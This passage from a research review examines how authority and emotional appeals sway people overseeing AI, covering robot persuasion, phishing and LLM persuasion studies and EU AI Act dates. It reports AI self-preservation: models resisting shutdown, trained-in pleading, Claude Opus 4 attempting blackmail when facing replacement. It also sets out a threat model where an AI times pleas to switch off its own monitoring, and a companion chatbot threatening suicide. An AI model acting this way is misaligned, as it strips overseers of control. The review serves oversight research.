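In these relationships, people did respond to a chatbot's apparent needs. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it worried he would stop talking to it when life got better, and he immediately asked what was wrong. Guilt and a sense of duty seem much more plausible in these relationships than after 15 minutes with Jessie.

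Companion chatbots' emotional appeals didn't reliably stop people from leaving. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam. She said its farewell "made me second-guess everything", but the relationship still ended. Another woman's companion threatened to kill itself if she left. The threat frightened her, but she left anyway, and the experience put her off trying another companion. A third participant went back after trying to leave, but he blamed the companions' lifelike faces and gestures, not their pleas.

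Sixteen volunteers can't show how often pleas succeed, and people who gave in completely may be less likely to describe a companion as manipulative. The volunteers had also chosen a romantic partner, whereas an overseer deals with the AI as a coworker. But attachment doesn't require romance, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that, according to attachment theory, people become attached to partners they find safe and reliable. Companies want their work agents to be both.

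## Experiments that compare authority with emotion

Most studies of deference test one kind of message at a time, so comparing authority with emotion usually means comparing different people doing different tasks. The best evidence on which has more influence comes from a few experiments that vary the kind of appeal within a single design, though few of them compared authority directly with emotion.

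### Emotion against logic in a guessing game

In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat (2019) asked 200 people to guess how many jelly beans were in a jar. Two robots suggested different numbers, and each tried to persuade the person with one of ten strategies. These ranged from a polite request to "You would be an idiot if you didn't take my guess", according to the University of Toronto engineering faculty's news site.

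Emotional and logical appeals had the most influence, with emotion narrowly ahead. In the emotional appeal, the robot clutched its hands to its chest and said, "It would make me happy if you used my guess." In the logical one, it pointed repeatedly at the jar, as if counting, and said its computer vision system could detect the number.

The label "logical" overstates the appeal, which contained no argument anyone could check. In it, the robot claimed a special ability, which is an authority cue. In the emotional appeal, the robot asked for something on its own behalf, which is a mild plea. The game therefore came close to comparing authority with emotion directly, and the two had nearly equal effects.

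Saunderson and Nejat call the study exploratory, which fits its small size. If the ten strategies were used equally often, each was tried only about 40 times, too few to show which of the top two worked better. Each strategy also had its own gestures, so the clutched hands may have influenced people as much as the words.

In a follow-up, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022), one robot used either the emotional or the logical strategy while the other behaved neutrally. This time emotion clearly had more influence than logic or neutral behaviour. Technical training did not protect people from the robots' influence in general, as people in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities did.

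Very little depends on a jelly-bean guess, and most people know that theirs is poor, so they lose almost nothing by changing it to please a robot. A reviewer who has just opened a database and seen that it is the only copy would have to go against something they know, with much more at stake.

### A robot that persuaded less when it was in charge

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) tested authority based on position. In the experiment, 32 people did attention and memory tasks, such as working out where a list of directions led on a grid. Participants gave a first answer, heard a suggestion from the humanoid robot Pepper and then gave a final answer. For half, a human researcher ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper. For the rest, Pepper ran the experiment and no human was in the room.

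Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports success of about 60% for Pepper as a helper, and about 25% among men and 45% among women when it was in charge. It is unclear from the article whether the 60% is a share of people or a measure of how far their answers moved. With only 16 people in each group, the gap between men and women could easily be due to chance.

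Saunderson suggests that people didn't see the robot as a legitimate authority, or felt that it threatened their autonomy, which would be reactance. But the groups also differed in whether a human endorsed the robot. In a recording included in Karen Hopkin's podcast *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, the human experimenter takes a participant's first answer and then asks, "Ok, and Pepper, what do you think?" The person in charge invited the helper robot to speak, while nobody endorsed the robot experimenter. People may have been responding to that endorsement rather than rejecting a robot in charge.

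Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it deducted money for wrong ones. U of T Engineering describes the reward round as coming first. If everyone did the rounds in that order, people may have relied on the robot less in the second round because they had got used to the tasks.

A gentler manner also seems to help when a robot asks for a favour. In another study, Saunderson and Nejat gave people scenarios in which a robot asked for help. People were more willing to help when the robot asked indirectly, and when they already knew the robot.

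### Changing a judgment and extending an action

These findings need not conflict with those of the obedience experiments, because the persuasion experiments tested whether people would change a judgment after hearing a suggestion, whereas the obedience experiments tested whether they would carry on with something they would rather stop. Many people kept renaming files or pressing shock switches for a robot, but they could keep renaming files without believing that the files needed new names.

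When the robot Pepper was in charge, it told participants to come in, sit down and start the tasks. According to Popular Science, everyone finished the study, so people followed Pepper's instructions even though they often rejected its claims.

Another difference is that the 2021 study compared a robot in charge with the same robot as a helper, while most of the obedience experiments compared a robot in charge with a human in charge. A robot in charge could do worse in both comparisons and still be obeyed a great deal. If people doubt that a robot has the right to run an experiment, they should take its advice less seriously than a helper robot's and obey it less than they would a person.

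An approval request can influence both what a reviewer believes and what the reviewer does. "Approve the deletion now" might not convince a reviewer that the deletion is safe, but the reviewer might still approve it. The finding that a robot should avoid authority to be persuasive is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would not follow an agent's orders.

### Friendliness against expertise

In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues had the robot Pepper lead people through a dull wrist exercise. People could stop at any time, and the exercise ended after 30 turns. Beforehand, Pepper held one of four short conversations with them. It asked how the person felt and responded sympathetically, claimed to share the person's exercise preferences, said that physiotherapists had programmed it, or, as a neutral baseline, chatted about itself,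 transport and the weather.

| Conversation | People | Average wrist turns | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 15.1 | – |
| Expertise | 20 | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| Goodwill | 28 | 24.9 | 9.8 |
| Similarity | 20 | 25.3 | 10.2 |

Goodwill and similarity reliably increased the amount of exercise. The effect of expertise wasn't statistically reliable, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 10 turns, so expertise could have been nearly as effective. The difference between expertise and the two friendly conversations wasn't statistically reliable either. The experiment is good evidence that friendliness increases exercise, but it doesn't establish that it does so more than expertise.

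The expertise conversation may have had little room to raise people's ratings of Pepper's expertise, which already averaged 4.02 out of 5 before it spoke. The drawing of a policeman on Chrome's warnings may have failed for a similar reason.

The robot in this experiment showed goodwill through ordinary warmth, which is much milder than begging. Ratings of its likeability and credibility did not differ reliably between the four groups, and they did not predict how much participants exercised. An overseer who sincerely reports being unaffected by an agent's friendly manner could therefore be wrong.

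### Does emotion backfire on people who have reasons?

An overseer's decisions are supposed to be based on reasons, and one theory of persuasion predicts that emotional appeals work badly on opinions based on reasons. Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, tested this prediction with 115 people recruited online. They first asked participants what they thought of robot psychologists and sorted the answers by whether they seemed to be based on feelings or reasons. About 70% seemed to be based on feelings.

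Participants then watched a video of Pepper arguing that robots could do a psychologist's job. In the emotional version, Pepper described counselling a woman who had become severely depressed after losing her baby. In the logical version, Pepper listed four reasons, including that a client's distress would not affect it. Participants rated robot psychologists before and after the video on a scale from −12 to 12.

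The more effective appeal depended on whether a person's initial opinion was based on feelings or reasons (p = 0.014 across all 115 people). Among people whose opinion improved, those who had started from feelings gained 5.3 points after the emotional appeal and 2.2 after the logical one. Among people whose opinion got worse, those who had started from reasons lost 7.1 points after the emotional appeal and 3.3 after the logical one. Alam and colleagues interpret the second result as a backfire.

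That result is fragile because it comes from only 17 people. The researchers also selected them by what happened after the video, so the comparison is no longer randomized. For example, if an appeal pleased nearly everyone but infuriated three people, a comparison that counted only those three would make the appeal look bad.

Pepper's accent also differed between the two appeals, so some participants may have been reacting to the voice. The researchers gave it an Indian English voice for the emotional appeal and a British one for the logical appeal because, in pilot tests, the scripts alone did not differ in how much emotion they aroused.

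Across all participants, opinions fell by about 1.2 points after the videos, so neither kind of appeal worked well. The experiment offers some support for the idea that reasoned opinions resist emotional appeals, but not enough to assume that a well-informed reviewer would be unaffected by a plea.

### Authority and liking in phishing emails

Phishing research has much larger samples and studies more realistic decisions. Companies and universities send staff or students fake phishing emails and record who clicks. Nobody should comply with these emails, so any extra compliance a cue produces is wrongful deference. Most of the emails imitate a colleague or an organisation rather than an AI, but many look like system messages, such as password resets and file-sharing notices.

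The strongest design is a 2014 field experiment by Wright and colleagues, which *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises in a review of earlier studies. The researchers sent 2,624 students an email that led to a fake university login page. The email had 64 versions, one for each combination of six persuasion techniques (2⁶). If every version was sent equally often, each technique was present in about 1,300 emails and absent from another 1,300, so one experiment could test all six with a large sample.

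Liking most increased the number of students who entered their passwords. Scarcity, social proof (pointing out that others have complied) and reciprocity (offering something first) also increased it. Appealing to consistency made no difference, and authority reduced it.

Other studies disagree about authority:

- Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed nine fake emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body. Authority and urgency both went with more clicks, and authority had the stronger effect.
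- *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), a long-running study of employee training, found that authority increased clicks more than any other psychological technique.
- *Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks* tested five emails on 56,000 people at a multinational financial organisation. Social proof worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity.
- Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, found no meaningful link between authority and unsafe actions in more than 13,000 emails to about 1,300 employees.

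Differences between workplaces probably explain some of this. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that the rate of dangerous responses varied so much between organisations that results from one organisation did not generalise across industries. Students may also have less reason than employees to obey an official-sounding email.

People may also have learned to treat authority as a sign of fraud. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment by Lawson and colleagues in which people were more likely to judge an email as phishing if it used authority or scarcity, and as genuine if it used liking. This suspicion might not carry over to AI agents. Employees have had years of training to be wary of urgent emails from the chief executive, but a notice about a policy check is a normal part of an agent's work.

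### What the click rates can and can't show

Tóth and colleagues report that appeals to altruism had the strongest link with unsafe actions, ahead of emails that seemed to come from inside the company. Fear and curiosity had weaker links. All the correlations were small, at 0.07 or less.

The individual emails make the finding about altruism look doubtful. The researchers marked six of their 31 emails as altruistic:

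| Email | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| A colleague mentioned you in a work-tracking system | 36.0% |
| New document to sign | 12.5% |
| Update your personal information for HR | 10.8% |
| Quick approval or call follow-up | 10.6% |
| You have two new messages in Teams | 2.6% |
| "Can you assist me with this?" | 0.8% |

The email that most plainly asked for help failed almost completely. The successful ones look like routine office work, so employees may have clicked because handling such messages is part of their job. The researchers also marked all six emails as appealing to curiosity. The email with the 36% rate went to only two of the 30 groups of employees.

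By contrast, about three-quarters of the 31 emails counted as authoritative, including a shipping notice and a webinar invitation, which left few non-authoritative emails for comparison. Because each email combined several cues with its own subject matter, the study can't isolate the effect of any one cue.

The subject of a message can influence people more than the type of appeal it uses. Hydari and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, who sent eight different emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. Fear may have contributed, but framing the emails around losses rather than gains had mixed results. The threat seems to have worked because it concerned something students needed. An agent that knows what an overseer is working on could make almost any appeal similarly relevant.

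Positive feelings can work better than negative ones. In a 2024 experiment with 474 students, Tian and colleagues varied whether an email was pleasant or unpleasant, how strong an emotion it aroused, and how certain it seemed. Pleasant and uncertain emails got more clicks, while the strength of the emotion made no clear difference.

Different people may also be vulnerable to different cues. In Hydari and colleagues' data from 17 phishing tests at a university, employees who clicked on one fake email were more likely to click on the next, especially if the two used similar cues. Training a company's reviewers to spot begging might not protect those who trust official notices.

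### Appeals written by language models

Experiments with language models have large samples too, but they rarely assign people to receive either an authority cue or an emotional appeal. The Google DeepMind study, for example, included no authority cue.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how often a model could talk people into a false answer. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

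People followed Claude's false answers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. Much of that was not deference, because people working alone also got many questions wrong. Accuracy was 70.2% alone and 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer, so wrongful deference was

D = (1 − 0.551) − (1 − 0.702) = 0.449 − 0.298 ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20. The human persuaders managed about 8. Both models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

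Participants knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI, so Claude's influence came from what it wrote, not its name. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude seemed more certain than the human persuaders. Participants complied more with persuaders who used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and Claude used these words more than people did. Participants also complied more when messages had a more positive tone. The first pattern suggests that authority increased compliance, and the second suggests that emotion did, but the researchers did not assign either style at random, so the experiment can't show which one caused people to comply.

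As the quiz went on, people's compliance with Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their compliance with false answers from human persuaders stayed level. An agent that deals with the same overseer every day may not be able to rely on confident prose for long.

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 people chose between two advertisements for the same phone, one made with AI and one made by people. Both advertisements used the same persuasion principle. People chose the AI advertisement 63.0% of the time when that principle was authority, 62.5% for popularity with other users, 59.5% for rational product features and 51.5% for scarcity. These percentages compare AI with human advertisements within each principle, so they don't directly rank authority above scarcity.

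However, participants never chose between an authority advertisement and a scarcity one. The percentages measure how far AI outdid human designers at each technique, so they could be the same even if both scarcity advertisements were excellent and both authority ones were poor. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that people resist urgent sales tactics whoever writes them. This is plausible, but they measured which advertisements people preferred, not whether anyone bought a phone.

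Even within one experiment, measuring opinions rather than actions can change whether authority or emotion has the larger effect, as it did in the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Why no common ranking follows

| Task | Stakes | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the number of jelly beans | Almost none | A neutral robot, in the follow-up | Emotion over a claim of ability |
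| Memory and attention tasks | Small payments | Own first answer | Robot as helper over robot in charge |
| Wrist exercise | Mild boredom | Neutral conversation | Friendliness; no reliable difference from expertise |
| Rating robot psychologists | None | Own earlier rating | Depended on the basis of the opinion |
| Entering a password (students, 2014) | A possible stolen account | Email without the technique | Liking; authority reduced compliance |
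| Clicking on a work email (financial firm) | A possible security breach | Emails using other techniques | Social proof, then authority |
| Clicking on a work email (Tóth and colleagues) | A possible security breach | Emails without the cue | Altruism; authority made no difference |
| Quiz with false advice | Small payments | Quiz taken alone | Not tested |
| Choosing an advertisement | None | Human-made advertisement using the same principle | Not tested |

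Emotion or friendliness wins more often than authority in this table, but the tally doesn't reliably show which appeal is stronger. "Authority" covers a robot that claimed it could see every jelly bean, a robot that ran an experiment and an email that looked official. "Emotion" covers a robot's happiness, friendly conversation and a story about a dead child. Most of the studies tested only one or two examples of each appeal, so one appeal may have won because its message was better written, not because that kind of appeal is more powerful. Modic and Anderson's comparison of malware warnings has the same weakness.

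The baselines are just as varied. Friendliness added ten wrist turns compared with a neutral conversation, while authority helped an AI advertisement beat a human one, and these two results can't be put on one scale. The stakes are also low in almost all the experiments except the phishing studies, and no experiment gave participants the job of checking a machine's work.

### The missing experiment

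A better test would give everyone the same oversight task and cross authority with emotion, so that some people see each kind of message, some see both and some see neither. Reviewers could judge an agent's requests to delete files, with each request appearing in one of four versions:

| | No plea | Plea |
|---|---|---|
| **No authority cue** | The request alone | The agent begs the reviewer not to let the company shut it down |
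| **Authority cue** | "Policy check passed" | Both messages |

Some deletions would be safe and others harmful, and a reviewer who opened the file would be able to tell which. The researchers could then measure wrongful deference to each message, and also whether the two messages strengthen or weaken each other when they appear together. Among harmful requests, that interaction is

I = [P(approve with both) − P(approve with plea)] − [P(approve with cue) − P(approve with neither)]

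Suppose reviewers approve 30% of harmful requests with neither message, 40% with the policy notice, 36% with the plea and 38% with both. The notice adds ten percentage points without the plea but only two with it, so the interaction, I, is −8 points. This might happen because pleading makes the agent seem less official. The interaction could also be positive, if pity gave reviewers a motive to approve and the notice gave them an excuse. Studies that test authority and emotion separately can't detect either pattern.

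The experiment would need many more people than the robot studies had. If each reviewer judged one harmful request, having the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 reviewers per version. Detecting a ten-point interaction would take about 700 per version, or 2,800 in all. The experiment could use fewer people if each judged many requests, but harmful ones would have to be rare enough that reviewers didn't start expecting them.

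The 2014 phishing experiment by Wright and colleagues came closest to this structure, because it combined six techniques and had thousands of participants. But every email was fake, so the experiment couldn't show whether a technique also made people accept more of the requests they should accept. The new experiment would also need several wordings of each message, so that the result didn't depend on one unusually good plea. It would need a separate version in which the agent gives an order, because authority based on position may work differently from authority based on expertise.

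Finally, the researchers should ask reviewers after each decision how likely they think it is that the deletion was safe. A reviewer who approves a harmful deletion and now believes the file was a duplicate has been persuaded. A reviewer who approves it but still thinks it is probably a mistake has given in to an order or a plea, and better evidence about the file might not help them.

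## What each channel does to oversight

The damage a channel does to oversight depends on both how often machines use it and how people respond to it. A confident answer that sways one overseer in ten could do more harm than a plea that sways one in three, if assistants answer every request confidently but almost never plead.

### The appeals assistants make unprompted

In everyday conversation, assistants mostly give reasons. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five language models and artificial users. The conversations began with questions from Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. In one set, the models had no instruction to persuade, and in the other they were told to be as persuasive as possible. Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasion techniques.

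Without any instruction to persuade, the models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of comments by Reddit users answering the same questions. The Reddit users appealed to negative emotions more often, by about ten percentage points, and only they made threats. When told to persuade, the models appealed to logic in 77.4% of their replies and nearly stopped inviting users to reflect for themselves.

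The audit found at least one technique in all but three of the 7,657 uninstructed replies, so its "persuasion" label covers almost any useful explanation. The audit is therefore better evidence of which channel assistants use, which is plain answers with reasons, than of how hard they try to persuade.

The mix of appeals varied with the subject of the conversation. Replies about mental health offered encouragement 53.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% overall. Requests for approval to delete files may contain few emotional appeals because the subject is dry, but the audit didn't include any approval requests.

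The mix of appeals also varied between models. Alibaba's Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 points more often than the average, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 60 models on nine scenes in which a user pushed them to give way. Whether a model named a feeling, gave a warning or offered an alternative depended on which company had made it. A business's choice of supplier therefore partly determines which appeals its overseers will face.

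*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, also reports that models use rational persuasion more than emotional persuasion by default. The researchers had 12 models, all now old, argue about controversial subjects such as the death penalty. The arguments contained the fewest emotional words when the prompt didn't specify a style, but they also contained the fewest words associated with reasoning. The result is therefore clearer evidence that models default to flat language than that they default to logic. Even this "default" prompt asked the models to change someone's mind, which few users ask for.

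The same researchers found appeals to authority in 45.6% of 517 replies, but this figure also doesn't measure how often models make such appeals by default, because these models were told to be either rational or emotional.

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and felt drawn to another, and asked each model for its thoughts. In a sample of 28 replies, one of the researchers found appeals to authority in 17, to commitment or consistency in 23, and to liking in 7.

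The 17 replies can't show how often assistants use authority, because the researchers chose four replies from each point on a seven-point scale, from strong discouragement to strong encouragement. As a result, 16 of the 28 were strongly worded, although most models seldom wrote so strongly. The assistants also usually invoked an outside authority, such as a religious leader, a scholar or a sacred text. A reply that sends a user to a priest may make that user rely less on the machine.

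Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a side to argue for. Its most common manipulative cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of an out-group, whether or not it was told to manipulate. Appeals to fear or guilt may be rare when an assistant only answers questions, but more common when it is trying to get a request approved.

### Arguing and pleading against shutdown

The closest measurement of pleading comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. One of the eight behaviours they studied was verbal resistance to shutdown, which includes arguing to stay on, stalling, bargaining and appealing to the user's guilt.

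The researchers wrote 80 prompts and in most of them told the model that someone was about to shut it down, pause it or replace it. A second model scored each reply from 0 for no resistance to 1 for clear resistance. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, averaged less than 0.06 before the extra training.

About 150 ordinary-looking examples could raise that score. Of the 64 training sets the researchers examined closely, about two-thirds increased resistance to shutdown, although only eight were designed to. The researchers suspect that training made the model more willing to discuss its shutdown at all. Before training, it had often replied with a stock disclaimer. When machine-learning researchers read the examples and tried to predict a behaviour they would produce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

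A company could therefore unintentionally make its assistant more likely to plead, and see nothing odd in the data. But the increases were often modest, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading assistant has.

Researchers have tested how leading models act rather than what they say. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a series of questions and learned partway that their next step would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Telling models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that those models had misunderstood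 the instruction or given the task priority.

These results are reassuring about some models from 2025, but we can learn little from them about pleas, because a model could beg and still shut down when told to, or disable the script without pleading. Neither kind of test measures how often a leading assistant pleads when someone is really about to switch it off.

### An estimate with invented numbers

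Even without that figure, a rough calculation can show which unknowns matter most:

failures per year = decisions × share in which the machine is wrong × wrongful deference × share not caught later

Each share applies only to the cases left by the one before it. "Not caught later" means the share of wrongly approved requests that nobody reverses in time. The formula leaves out mistakes the overseer would have made without the machine's message.

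Suppose a reviewer handles 80 approval requests on each of 260 working days, or 20,800 a year. The company also decides to shut an agent down twice a year. It is right both times, and the agent pleads both times. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Routine approvals | Shutdown decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 20,800 | 2 |
| Share in which the machine is wrong | 0.01 | 1 |
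| Wrongful deference | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share not caught later | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Failures per year | About 100 | 0.3 |

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The 0.6 is lower because a working reviewer has more to lose by approving one. The 0.3 is close to the effect of the robot's plea in the German switch-off experiment. It may be too high for a dangerous system, since leaving the robot on harmed nobody.

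On these numbers, about 100 routine approvals go wrong each year, or two a week, and about 0.3 shutdowns fail each year, or one every three years. A failed shutdown would therefore have to do about 333 times as much harm as a bad approval (100 / 0.3) for the two problems to matter equally.

If an average bad approval takes four hours to repair, a failed shutdown breaks even at about 1,330 hours of repairs, or eight months of one person's work. An agent that keeps running in a company's live systems when it should have stopped could easily do that much damage.

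However, the average bad approval may do more damage than the typical one. Suppose one in a thousand destroys something that takes 40,000 hours to rebuild, while the rest still take four hours each to fix. The average rises to 44 hours, and a failed shutdown now has to lose about seven years of work to match it. At 100 bad approvals a year, this would happen about once a decade, so a company could go years without noticing that its average was so high.

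### What changes the ranking

Better evidence about how well pleas work would not change the estimated number of failures much. Even if every plea succeeded and nobody stepped in later, only two shutdowns a year would fail. If an order such as "Approve the deletion now" raised wrongful deference in routine approvals by ten percentage points, it would add about 17 failures. This makes the effect of orders on reviewers, which is untested, one of the more valuable things to measure.

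Other changes make a larger difference. The last column shows how many times worse a critical failure must be than a bad approval for the two to do equal harm.

| Change to the invented numbers | Bad approvals per year | Critical failures per year | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.3 | 333 |
| Ten reviewers, still two shutdowns | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3,330 |
| Every plea works and nobody steps in | 100 | 2 | 50 |
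| An automated check blocks 89% of harmful requests | 11 | 0.3 | 37 |
| The agent is wrong a hundredth as often | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| The agent pleads at 12 critical moments when nobody else is watching | 100 | 3.6 | 28 |
| The same 12 pleas, each with an official-looking notice | 100 | 7.2 | 14 |

The automated check and the more reliable agent both reduce bad approvals without affecting failed shutdowns. As companies reduce bad approvals, pleas account for a larger share of the remaining failures. The gain from reliability could be smaller than in the table, because people who rarely see an error may check even less. A more reliable agent should also need to be shut down less often.

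The rows with 12 critical moments describe an agent that has its own aims and could choose when to make its appeal, whereas the starting numbers assume that harmful requests are accidents that happen at random. Once a month, such an agent might ask to switch off its own monitoring while the reviewer is working alone, and plead only then. All 12 requests in a year would be harmful, and no colleague would be there to catch the reviewer's mistake. Even if each plea worked no better than before, failures would rise twelvefold.

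The last row assumes that adding a notice such as "Policy check passed" raises wrongful deference from 0.3 to 0.6. This is a guess, since the two messages could also weaken each other. If the automated check also ran and missed all 12 requests, the break-even point would fall to about 1.5. The two problems would then be almost equally serious even if a critical failure were only slightly worse than an ordinary one.

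The formula also treats review and shutdown decisions as separate, although they affect each other. Ordinary deference during review can cause a shutdown to fail in two ways. If a reviewer trusts the agent's reports and misses signs of misbehavior, nobody considers shutting it down, the agent makes no plea, and the failure isn't counted in the second column of the first table. A reviewer can also disable the stop button through a routine approval, for example by clicking "approve" on a permission change that lets the agent restart itself.

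### Routine deference or manipulation?

People who worry most about routine deference can point to the number of decisions involved. Such deference can cause harm even when the machine has no goals of its own and no message looks suspicious. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued similarly that working with agents wears away the skill needed to judge them.

The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment or act against their own values. They used AI models to classify the conversations so no one had to read them.

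Users often put the machine in charge themselves. They more commonly treated it as an expert or mentor, but in the most serious cases they called it "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. They also seemed to like the result, since conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse.

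Clear harm was rare. About one in 5,500 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had taken an action they regretted, such as sending a message the AI had written. The true rate is probably higher, because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

The study is weaker evidence about overseers, because the researchers were looking for distorted beliefs and values, and their first filter removed purely technical conversations. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 8% of those about relationships, but the software figure probably leaves out cases such as a programmer approving a disastrous command without reading it.

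People who worry most about attachment and manipulation think the rare cases matter more. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, warned in a 2025 essay that many people will come to believe AI systems are conscious because they seem conscious, and will campaign for their rights. Anyone who believes a system is conscious has a moral reason to hesitate before switching it off.

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider the narrower danger of an AI with harmful goals manipulating employees of the company that built it. They argue that such an AI would probably try this, because people are often the weakest part of a security system. As evidence that an AI might attempt manipulation, they cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it was about to be replaced. They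 also argue that the attempt would probably succeed against a company without specific defences, and could be catastrophic if an employee helped the AI copy itself outside the company.

In one scenario, the AI convinces employees that it deserves moral concern and that the company wrongs it by restricting it. The employees then campaign on its behalf in good faith. The AI's appeal is a plea in the sense used here, but it works through argument as well as pity, so an overseer who has learned to ignore begging may still find it persuasive.

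The argument has weak points. It assumes a system with persistent goals that conflict with the company's, and the blackmail took place in a scenario designed to test for it. Dassanayake and colleagues also thought it unlikely that 2025 models could carry out advanced attacks, though models have become much more capable since, so their assessment is less reassuring now.

The two positions overlap. In another of the scenarios, an AI helps safety researchers for months, then asks for more access and says, "doesn't my track record demonstrate good faith?" The attack works because the researchers have come to trust it, so routine deference would be the first stage of manipulation as well as a problem in its own right. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in ordinary use, where treating the AI as an authority and being attached to it were the two factors most strongly linked to signs of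 actual harm. This is only a correlation, and people already in difficulty may be more likely to do both.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a machine's harmful requests are accidents. If they are, most will arrive among thousands of ordinary requests, and routine deference is the greater threat. But if a system can choose when to make a harmful request, the number of ordinary decisions is a poor measure of the risk, because one well-timed appeal could be enough to cause harm.

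Dassanayake and colleagues propose defences that would help in either case. A company can monitor conversations for signs of manipulation, control what information passes between the AI and its staff, and train staff to resist. Requiring a second person to approve critical actions would also reduce the share of failures that nobody catches, as long as the AI can't appeal to both people.

### How the EU AI Act divides the problem

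The EU's AI Act deals with the two dangers in separate articles. Article 14, on human oversight, covers automation bias and a stop button. Article 5 bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A plea that delays a harmless shutdown by ten seconds would not qualify, although one that kept a dangerous system running might. They argue that companies testing a model before release should count attempts at manipulation even when they fail. At that stage, developers can measure what a model says much more easily than they can predict the harm.

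An order from an agent that management has put in charge fits neither article well. The order doesn't have to deceive anyone or exploit a weakness, and a reviewer who obeys an order they believe is wrong isn't relying too much on the machine's answer.

The articles also apply at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. These are the dates for the duties that bear most directly on deference:

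| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Helping staff understand AI | 2 February 2025, since amended |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems built into products (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives the start date for Article 5. The additional Article 5 bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern intimate images made without consent and material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They don't extend the rules on manipulation. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the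 delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

So in December 2026, the ban on harmful manipulation is in force, but the duty to design systems against automation bias is not. In the invented example, the law covers manipulation, which causes 0.3 failures a year, before automation bias, which causes 100. That order makes sense if lawmakers think manipulation is worse in kind, or if companies need more time to redesign their systems than to stop manipulating people.

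In the meantime, the main protection against routine deference is the duty to help staff understand AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that this duty still applies to companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them. Judging by the flight simulator students and the doctors in Pakistan, training alone offers only modest protection.

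The transparency duties, which the law firm Cobalt confirms have applied since 2 August 2026, include telling people when they are dealing with an AI. This helps someone who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but it does much less for an overseer, who already knows. People in the switch-off experiments gave in even though they were obviously dealing with a robot.

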